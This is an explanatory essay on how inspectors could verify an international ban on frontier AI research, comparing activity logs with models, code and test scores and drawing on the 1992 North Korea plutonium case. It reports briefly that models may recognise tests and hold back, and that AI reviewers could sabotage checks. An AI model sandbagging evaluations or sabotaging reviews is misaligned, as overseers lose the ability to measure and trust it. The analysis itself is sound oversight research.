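# Judging AI Research by the Models and Code It Produces Instead of Its Activity Logs

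## What logs, checkpoints, code and test scores can each show

Several research groups have proposed that governments agree to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people until someone knows how to build them safely. Such an agreement would have to restrict research as well as computer chips, because better training methods can make up for fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the prohibited work "restricted research" and the body that checks compliance the "verification authority". The authority could read the records of what a developer's staff and AI systems did. It could also examine the products of that work: the models, the code, and what the models can do. Products are attractive as evidence because a developer can edit a record more easily than it can fake a working model, but it is much less clear whether a product can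 prove a breach without the records.

### How developers make a model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The first stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result with selected data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

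A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the quality of its answers can still vary. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per use but gives better results on hard problems. An AI agent is a model inside software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task with little human help.

AI agents now do a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides the work into six phases, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and high-level planning was a minimal share of their output. By mid-August the research organisation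 was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

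### What each piece of evidence contains

An activity log records what people or agents did, in order, including the jobs they ran, the tools they called, and their prompts, messages and code changes. Scher's list of records that an agreement might require developers to keep includes meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads. Such a log can show who did something, when, and often why. It can also be incomplete even if no one meant harm. OpenAI concedes that its figures on agents cover most but not all of their use, because the tools change so fast.

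Logs also measure effort much better than progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, and argued only that what a researcher gets done had more than doubled (some colleagues disagreed even with that). METR (2026) spent over $10,000 on agents that tried to optimise NanoGPT, a small language-model project. That work would have produced long logs, but METR estimated an "expenditure horizon", roughly the amount up to which such spending is worthwhile, of between $0 and $3,000.

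An artifact is a product that an inspector can examine without its history. Research code shows which methods a developer has, down to the details of how the network learns, but not whether a person or an agent thought of them. The code's edit history may show that, but it is a log and has a log's weaknesses. An inspector can run and test a checkpoint, but it is a very large set of numbers with no readable account of how they were produced.

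A model's test score depends on the test as well as on the model. It also varies with elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A good score is therefore evidence of an ability, but a poor one may only mean that the elicitation was inadequate.

It is easy to mistake a measure of activity for a measure of what was produced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel to a report with the same main title, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code changed and research experiments as outputs, alongside an index of what OpenAI's models can do. That is reasonable for a company studying its own productivity, but a verification authority should group the number of experiments with the logs, because a lab can run many experiments without making any improvement.

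### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a poor measure of progress over time, because models soon score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI was using 41, which it linked through models that had been tested on several of them. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve relates these to the expected score: expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. In an example from Epoch AI, a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI,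 where the slope is 0.21. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, and gives each model an average value with a 90% range around it. Epoch sets the units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and places every other model relative to them.

The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so an inspector can compare the index with a developer's declared compute without having assumed any link between the two. A single value means nothing alone, as Epoch AI stresses, so the index is useful only for comparing models and tracking changes in the slope of the trend. The benchmarks' faults also affect the index, and developers who tune their models to well-known tests will get a score that is too high.

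### Capability caps and activity bans

An agreement can limit what models are able to do or how people improve them. Scher gives an example of the first kind, a capability cap under which a finished model might have to score below some threshold on tests of AI research skill. A model that actually has the forbidden ability violates such a cap no matter who built it or how, so its checkpoint is close to ideal evidence of a breach. The checkpoint is poor evidence of compliance, though, because nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

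A ban on automated research prohibits an activity, so a laboratory could violate it without improving its model. For example, it could set a thousand agents to look for better training methods and find nothing that works. Another laboratory could comply fully with the ban and still release a much better model because it bought more chips or because one of its staff had a good idea. A capability jump, meaning a rise larger than the earlier trend or the declared inputs would predict, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation.

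The jump is more informative under a broader agreement. The draft treaty Scher builds on would restrict both chips and research, so an improvement would indicate that at least one of the restrictions is failing, but not which one. Under a ban on automation alone, an improvement would not indicate that the ban is failing.

### What else could explain a jump

Suppose that a new model scores far above the trend. There are at least eight candidate explanations, and they often come in combination.

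- The developer used more training compute, either openly or on chips that it left out of its declaration.
- People found new methods, such as a better network design or a more efficient way to learn from each example.
- AI agents found new methods. This is the case that a ban on automated research is meant to catch.
- The training data got better. Scher expects such improvements to be hard to detect, and hard even to define in a treaty.
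- The developer used distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.
- The model spends more computation at the time of use, for instance on longer chains of reasoning.
- The testers got better at elicitation. OpenAI raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the interface through which programs call it.
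- The test questions, or close copies of them, leaked into the training data, so that the score rose and the ability did not.

An inspector who holds the old and the new checkpoint can test some of these explanations fairly easily. If the gap closes when both models run with the same settings and the same computation per question, then elicitation or computation at the time of use explains most of it. Questions that no developer has seen will expose leakage. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it can explain how a lagging developer caught up, but it cannot directly advance the best model in the world. If a leading developer says that it distilled its new model from a stronger unreleased one, the inspector has to ask how the stronger model was made.

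The possible causes of an improvement are harder to distinguish when several changes happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links an earlier speed-up to reasoning models, which brought more computation during use, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

The hardest distinction to draw is between new methods devised by people and new methods devised by AI, and a ban on automated research depends on it. The same algorithm in the same code produces the same model regardless of who thought of it, so no test of the checkpoint can determine who did. Logs are the natural place to look, but OpenAI's figures on human intervention suggest that even a complete log would often show a person and an agent working out the result together. The agreement would need to specify how much human steering makes research count as human.

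### How much of a jump is unexplained

An inspector can at least work out how much of a jump the declared compute accounts for. The usual bookkeeping, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies to Anthropic and its internal version of the ECI (the AECI), is a single multiplication:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. With a multiplier of 5, a training run does as well as one using five times as much computation under the old methods.

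Suppose a developer declares that its new model took four times the training compute of the previous one, but the old methods would have needed 20 times the compute to reach the same test results. The declaration leaves a fivefold gain (20 divided by 4) unexplained. New methods, better data or distillation could account for it. A false declaration could too, since a run that really used 20 times the compute, with no new methods, would give the same test results.

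The figure of 20 looks firmer than it is, because inspectors measure capability and have to infer effective compute from it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, supply a way to do so. Among models that share a training recipe, they assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

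Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models average 0.168, with 0.12 for one family and 0.20 for another. At the average value, a 20-fold rise in effective compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.5 on the paper's capability scale. The same gain corresponds to a 12-fold rise if k is 0.20 and a 66-fold rise if k is 0.12. Dividing by the declared factor of 4 leaves an unexplained rise of between threefold, the figure a developer under suspicion would argue for, and 17-fold.

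Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no fall to 50-fold. An unexplained fivefold efficiency gain over a year would have been unremarkable in the years they studied. Under a ban, such a gain is suspicious only to the extent that the ban should have made it rare, which depends on how much human research the agreement still permits.

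Cotra points out that, under this formula, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate while overall progress doubles, the multiplier must account for all of the extra progress. For example, if compute grows fourfold and the multiplier sixfold in an ordinary year, effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling that year's progress means growth of 24 × 24, or 576-fold. With compute still growing only fourfold, the multiplier must grow 144-fold, which equals almost 2.8 ordinary years of improvement in methods. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3. A moderate speedup in capabilities can therefore accompany a much larger speedup in the research behind them.

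### When a jump would be decisive

A jump is weaker evidence of a violation if the same jump would often occur without one. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there was a violation divided by its probability if there was none.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of developers violate the ban, and that a jump occurs in 60% of violations and 20% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Among 1,000 developers, 30 of the 50 violators and 190 of the 950 innocent developers would show a jump. Only 30 of the 220 developers with a jump, or about 14%, would have violated the ban. The jump nearly triples the probability of a violation, but most developers who show one are still innocent.

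Evidence is decisive when its likelihood ratio is large enough to overcome a low starting probability. Going from 5% to 95% requires a ratio of 361. If 60% of violations produce a jump in test score, a ratio that high means that no more than about one innocent developer in 600 could produce one too. That standard is very hard to meet because there are so many innocent ways to raise a score.

Ho and colleagues ran simulations that give some idea of real error rates. They generated artificial benchmark data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two to three months. On artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. With a false alarm rate of 38% instead of the invented 20%, an alarm raises the probability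 of a violation from 5% to only 12%, even if the method never misses a violation. Even that overstates the method's value, because a real acceleration across the industry need not involve a violation. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, and Scher likewise concludes that measured performance can "only indicate a need for further investigation".

Further investigation can make a jump much stronger evidence of a violation, because each rival explanation an inspector rules out makes an innocent jump less likely. Suppose verified compute records, a review of the training data and tests on fresh questions together cut the rate of jumps among non-violators from 20% to 2%, while the rate among violators stays at 60%. The probability of a violation after a jump is then 61%.

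The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that a developer is innocent. With the original numbers, 40% of violators and 80% of innocent developers show no jump, so its absence lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 2.6%. Some violators show no jump because their research failed. Others may have a better model that they have not shown to anyone, and an inspector cannot test a checkpoint without access to it.

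## North Korea's plutonium in 1992: a product that contradicted the records

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice between records and products, and in North Korea in 1992 the products were the better evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, compared North Korea's account of its plutonium with samples from the plant that had separated it. The samples contradicted the account on several points but did not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out, which the IAEA still does not know.

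### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. A country that joins without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check the declaration. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea's inspection agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and it submitted its first declaration on 4 May.

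The dispute that followed was about reprocessing. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, leaving highly radioactive waste. *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a chapter from a Brookings history of the crisis, points out that the NPT does not forbid this. A country breaks the rules if it reprocesses fuel and hides the result.

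*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) details what officials told the inspectors. They described a single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990 at a plant in the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. They said the fuel came from damaged rods in a small reactor nearby and held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which they had recovered about 90 grams and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Albright estimates that it would have taken about 70 of the roughly 7,700 rods in the core to supply that much plutonium. The officials also mentioned a 1975 experiment that had separated a few grams from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

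Inspectors had little paperwork to check this against. North Korea produced few operating records for the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), it also told the agency that it had destroyed all of a pilot fuel factory's records in 1991, the year before inspections began.

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. By then, laboratories could analyse particles containing a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium, using a technique developed for inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea was not obliged to allow the wiping. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA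 officials recall that North Korea agreed because it did not know how much the samples could reveal.

### How americium dates plutonium

Plutonium has several isotopes, which are forms of the element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241. The National Isotope Development Center's *Plutonium-241* (2024) lists its half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays, as 14.329 years. Reprocessing removes the americium from the plutonium. Americium then builds up again at a rate that no operator can change, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 indicates how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed.

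The arithmetic needs only the half-life. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 14.3 gives a decay constant of about 0.0485 per year. If a freshly purified sample contains 1,000 atoms of plutonium-241, then 1,000 × e^(−0.0485t) of them remain after t years, and the others have become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 gives:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

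After one year, about 953 of every 1,000 plutonium-241 atoms remain and 47 have turned into americium, a ratio of about 0.05. The ratio rises to about 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. An analyst who measures a ratio R calculates the years since the plutonium was purified, t = ln(1 + R) / 0.0485, and subtracts t from the date of the analysis to find the purification date.

The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is safe over a few years. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *United States of Americium* lists the half-life of americium-241 as 432.2 years, so less than half a percent decays in three years. The sample's size cancels out, so a speck from the wall of a glove box gives the same date as a kilogram.

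North Korea's declared campaign took place about two years before the IAEA began its analyses. If the declaration was true, every trace in the glove boxes should have had a ratio of roughly 0.10. According to Albright, the measurements indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which correspond to ratios of about 0.16, 0.10 and 0.05.

### How far to trust the dates

The method can be very accurate, but it can also be off by several months. Fitzgerald and Inn (2015), in *How Old Is It?*, dated a 38-year-old laboratory standard to within two weeks of its documented separation. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) reports dates for two reference materials from 1970, with errors of 22 and 184 days. These were modern measurements of much older plutonium, so they are only a rough guide to the errors in 1992. The choice of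 half-life matters less. Albright's worked equation uses an older figure of 13.2 years, which makes every age about 8% shorter but cannot make plutonium separated on one date appear to come from three.

A bigger worry is that something other than decay might have changed the ratio. If the original purification left behind americium equal to 5% of the plutonium-241, the sample would look a year too old. Mixing can also mislead, since equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would together look like plutonium from 1990. But leftover americium and contamination with older plutonium can only make a sample look older, so neither could make plutonium from 1990 look like plutonium from 1991.

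A better objection is that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory remove plutonium and americium at different rates and shift the date in either direction. The IAEA therefore took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistencies.

Even three reliable dates would not prove that North Korea had processed more fuel than it declared. Purifying the same batch three times would reset the plutonium's apparent age each time. North Korea would then have lied about the number of operations but would have no extra plutonium. The IAEA needed the waste to show that North Korea had processed more fuel.

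### Why the waste pointed to missing plutonium

The longer fuel stays in a working reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is a heavier isotope, plutonium-240. In Albright's figures for this type of reactor, the share rises from about 3% to 5.6% when the fuel's total energy output doubles. Reprocessing separates chemical elements but leaves the proportions of their isotopes essentially unchanged. The purified plutonium and the traces left in the waste should therefore have the same mix of isotopes if they came from the same fuel.

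The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match. Each had to have a counterpart that inspectors had not seen, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste. The inspectors also calculated that the reprocessed fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium.

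North Korea answered both points in a statement from its atomic energy department, which Pak (1995) passed on in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. The statement said scientists had poured solution from the 1975 experiment into the waste tank, which changed the composition of the waste. It blamed the other discrepancy on the IAEA, which it said had used an average irradiation figure instead of calculating one for the damaged rods.

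These explanations have some basis. Irradiation at the centre of a core can be several times higher than at the edge, and Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of the reactor, if right, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. The traces of recently purified plutonium in the glove boxes are much harder to explain. Old solution in a waste tank would not have put them there, at the other end of the process. Plutonium purified in 1975 would also have had an americium ratio of about 1.3 by 1992, far above the ratios for plutonium purified from 1989 to 1991.

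### Grams or kilograms

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors could date a trace from a ratio, but they couldn't use it to work out the total because the ratio is the same in a speck as in a kilogram. They considered two scenarios. If the extra plutonium came from the research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, but if it came from more of the small power reactor's fuel, it could have been several kilograms.

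Albright's upper estimate is 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two nuclear weapons, and it relies heavily on evidence about how North Korea ran the reactor. An American official said the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, which Albright reckons was long enough to unload at least half the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, or 7 to 14 kilograms in all, of which the plant might have recovered 90%. The top of that range is more than 100 times what North Korea declared. A trustworthy log of the 1989 shutdown would have narrowed the gap far more than another swipe sample from a glove box.

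### The special inspection and the refusal

The waste offered another way to estimate the quantity of plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from the United States showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores. Two IAEA officials had already visited one in September 1992 and had seen what appeared to be a one-storey building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which had since been covered with earth. At the other site, someone had covered the structures with soil and planted trees.

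North Korea would not let inspectors take samples at either site. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, a power that the IAEA had never used at an undeclared site. The request covered both sites and, according to the IAEA report, "relevant historical records". North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. It also objected to the use of another country's intelligence.

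The IAEA's governing board backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. The formal grounds were that North Korea had denied inspectors access, which left the IAEA unable to verify that no material had gone to weapons. The mismatched samples had justified the request for access, but the board did not need to decide how much plutonium North Korea had made. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, a day before it would have taken effect.

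The IAEA had another chance to settle the question in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. It wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and test whether they had been there since the reactor started in 1986. North Korea unloaded the fuel too fast for that and offered rods from the storage pond afterwards. The IAEA refused, because the rods were not much use as evidence without a record of where each one had been in the core.

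In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the plutonium programme. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes that the agreement also delayed access to the suspected waste sites for at least five years. North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It tested a nuclear device in 2006 and has admitted no inspectors since 2009. The IAEA (2022) reported that it still could not verify North Korea's declarations.

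### Would a trained model be as informative?

The plutonium was such good evidence because physics determines what inspectors should find if a declaration is true. The half-life is the same in every country, and one campaign should leave one date. Three dates are therefore very unlikely under an honest declaration, so they have a high likelihood ratio. No comparable law connects a model's weights with when or how a developer trained it. The closest substitute is the relationship between training compute and capability, but it is so much looser that a surprisingly good model may just come from an efficient developer.

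North Korea also could not easily alter the evidence. It could destroy documents and clean the glove boxes, but it could not slow the decay of plutonium-241 or make thousands of cubic metres of waste disappear. It could have refused the swipe samples, and a government that understood what they could reveal probably would have. A developer has far more control over a model, because it can train a checkpoint further and change all of its weights, or delete the intermediate checkpoints and leave no physical waste.

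One of the conditions that mattered in 1992 could still hold for AI models. Inspectors had a specific declaration to test, so they could show that North Korea's account was wrong without reconstructing what it had done. An AI agreement could require developers to declare the compute, data and methods behind each model, and give inspectors the right to check. A checkpoint that could not have come from the declared training run would then be evidence of a false declaration, even if nobody knew how the developer had made it.

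## A draft treaty and 28 ways to check a ban on AI research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a novel training method would count as a sign of a breach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligent AI before they build it. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

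### What the draft agreement restricts

The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a training run performs. It prohibits new runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low even by the standards of 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models. To make the limits enforceable, the draft also forbids anyone to keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

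Limits on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^22 FLOP run, which needs no approval, would match today's 10^24 FLOP runs in a little over four years. Progress can also come in bursts. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea".

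The draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Because the restriction depends on the topic of the research, inspectors would not have to work out whether a person or an AI agent had the idea, which is the hardest question under a ban that covers only automated research.

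Most of the draft's checks on research involve people, through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. They also include a check on products, in which inspectors would confirm that each monitored training run uses only approved methods, possibly from a whitelist. A novel method would be "evidence that restricted research had taken place".

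The focus on people is less useful now that agents do so much of the work at a company like OpenAI. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that this would be more invasive.

### Checks on products and checks on activity

Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with the draft treaty's research restrictions, and describes the paper as early work. Eight are for finding secret projects, and 12 are for "declared high-risk organisations", such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to accept monitoring. Five apply to monitored chips, and the last three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Many of the 28 rely on people or on control of the chip industry. The ones below examine a developer's products or its activity.

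| Check | What inspectors examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Products** | | |
| Evaluation for unexplained gains | What a model can do | Nobody can reliably predict capability from the inputs |
| AI-assisted code review | Research and production code, and possibly experiment logs | Inspectors must know that every review took place and that the reviewing AI is reliable |
| Review for novel methods | The code of training runs on monitored chips | Secret data centres escape it |
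| Review of training data | The examples used to train a model | Prohibited improvements are hard to define |
| **Activity** | | |
| Recordkeeping | Notes, code changes and compute workloads, on request | The evidence is weaker than what auditors on site could gather |
| Inference monitoring | Prompts, tool use and outputs | Users can disguise their work or use unmonitored chips |
| Embedded auditors | The daily work of a lab | Developers are likely to find them harder to accept than recordkeeping |
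| Chip-use monitoring | Signals such as power draw and memory traffic | Most realistic definitions of restricted research do not match a simple signal |

Scher ranks the checks within each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Of the 12 checks on declared organisations, code review ranks first, embedded auditors second, recordkeeping tenth and evaluation for unexplained gains eleventh. Among the checks on monitored chips, the review for novel methods ranks first and inference monitoring second. Scher therefore rates checks on code, one kind of product, far above checks on test scores.

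Embedded auditors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Recordkeeping is less demanding for a developer, which stores its own records and gives inspectors the ones they request. Scher suggests checking the records against products that inspectors can verify, such as the models a company releases. Another option is a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. This would make it hard to change an old entry without being noticed, but would not stop a company from leaving something out.

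Inference monitoring is the most direct way to catch automated research. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) would read all the input and output of the models on monitored chips and flag AI research. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects little trouble in adding AI research. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers all of a company's inference would be much harder.

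### Why a capability gain would be suspicious

Scher argues for testing models because, when compute and research are both restricted, any improvement in the models means that a restriction is failing. For example, suppose a developer trains a model in an approved run of 10^24 FLOP, and it performs as well as an older model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the old rate of progress, that fourfold gain in efficiency would have taken about 15 months of the research that the agreement was supposed to stop.

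Distillation could produce the same gain without new research. People would still be using models stronger than any the draft would let them train, and they could use these as teachers for smaller models. Unless the agreement also controlled distillation, small models could keep improving for some time even if everyone complied.

The main advantage of testing is that it requires little from the developer. Inspectors need access to the model, but they do not need the code, the records or on-site access. Scher recommends testing when inspectors can see little of the development process, perhaps because governments lack the political will to allow more. It could work if developers had to give inspectors access to each model before deploying it, but it cannot work if the whole project is secret.

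Scher gives two reasons why a test result can only prompt further investigation. First, researchers cannot reliably predict a model's capability from its inputs, so an inspector who finds a gain cannot be sure that it needs a special explanation. Second, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that holds back will score too low. This mostly casts doubt on a finding of no gain.

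Slow violations would be especially hard to detect this way. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, efficiency would grow by between 1% and 12% a year instead of tripling each year. Estimates of effective compute are far too rough to detect such small gains. Testing is therefore better suited to catching a breakthrough or a large secret programme than slow, small-scale illegal work. If AI agents replaced most of the researchers who stopped, progress would fall by less and would be easier to detect.

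### Looking for new methods in training code

The review for novel methods relies on rule-breakers eventually needing a large cluster. Suppose a group does restricted research on a small hidden cluster and finds a better way to train models. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so the group has to test its method at scale, and training a powerful model would take a great deal of compute anyway. Under the draft, the largest clusters are all monitored, and anyone who trains a model there must submit the code. Reviewers, probably using automated tools, then check that every algorithm is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If they find one that is neither, it probably came from restricted research, which inspectors can detect this way without any log of the research itself.

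A new algorithm in a developer's code is a much better sign of banned research than a jump in capability, which could also come from better elicitation, leaked test questions or extra chips. But inspectors need to know which algorithms existed when the agreement began. Labs keep many of their methods secret, so an old unpublished method could look new. Developers could declare their methods at the start, but they would have an incentive to include half-finished ideas they hoped to develop later. A new method also does not show who broke the rules, because the developer may have copied it from an outsider who published it illegally.

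Inspectors also have to know that the code they reviewed is the code that ran. One solution is to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which would be very hard to arrange.

The larger gap is that a group with enough secret chips could hide both its research and its training. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for any of these checks. The review for novel methods would still keep the group from using the largest known clusters.

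### Research on eight chips

Much useful research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, estimated how much compute went into developing the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Measured by total computation, the corresponding figure is around 10^21 FLOP.

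Both numbers are well below the draft's limits for unmonitored computing. Eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, are half of the 16 that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. A total of 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which a training run needs approval. Lowering the limits might not help much, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

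So complete and honest logs from every declared lab could still miss a lot of restricted research. If people run an experiment on eight hidden chips, only they have the logs. AI agents make this worse because they can think through ideas and write code on relatively few chips, and a secret project that uses them needs fewer human experts who might talk to an inspector.

Artifacts do not solve the problem at this stage either, because a small experiment does not produce a frontier model to test. It may produce only a few lines of code, or an idea that a researcher can remember and take to another job. Inspectors have their best chance of detecting the research later, when someone uses the idea in a large training run. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed more than eight H100s to develop, so hidden research of that kind would be somewhat easier to find.

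### The case for reading a lab's own records

Inspectors would have less need to infer what a lab is doing from its products if they could watch the work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that they could do so with existing technology. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use, and could question staff and examine the hardware.

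The argument relies on records these companies already keep. According to AI Frontiers, most of them capture employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and they constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Giving inspectors access could be as simple as changing some permissions. AI systems could search the material and pass anything suspicious to a person. To stop automated research, inspectors would audit the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long agents may work on their own, and track how much compute the company uses to run models internally. AI Frontiers suggests that hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors would be hard, comparing it to a plane taking off without air-traffic control noticing.

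This is convincing for large-scale automated research at a known lab. Thousands of agents use a lot of compute and leave a record of their prompts and tool calls, and it would be hard to hide all of that from people with access to the whole company. Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that physical access can often make up for verification technology that is not ready.

The case is weaker for small experiments. An inspector who starts with the biggest jobs may never get to one that runs on eight chips. Outside the lab, AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks might well reveal a large data centre, but they could miss eight chips in an ordinary office. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors might use a company's own AI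 agents to search its records. This seems unwise if those agents are under investigation, and Scher worries that systems used for review could be easy to trick or could sabotage the check.

Inspectors would also see the company's trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that both governments can already steal most of these through spies, hacking or employees who change jobs. That may be true, but a government might still refuse to give them to a rival openly.

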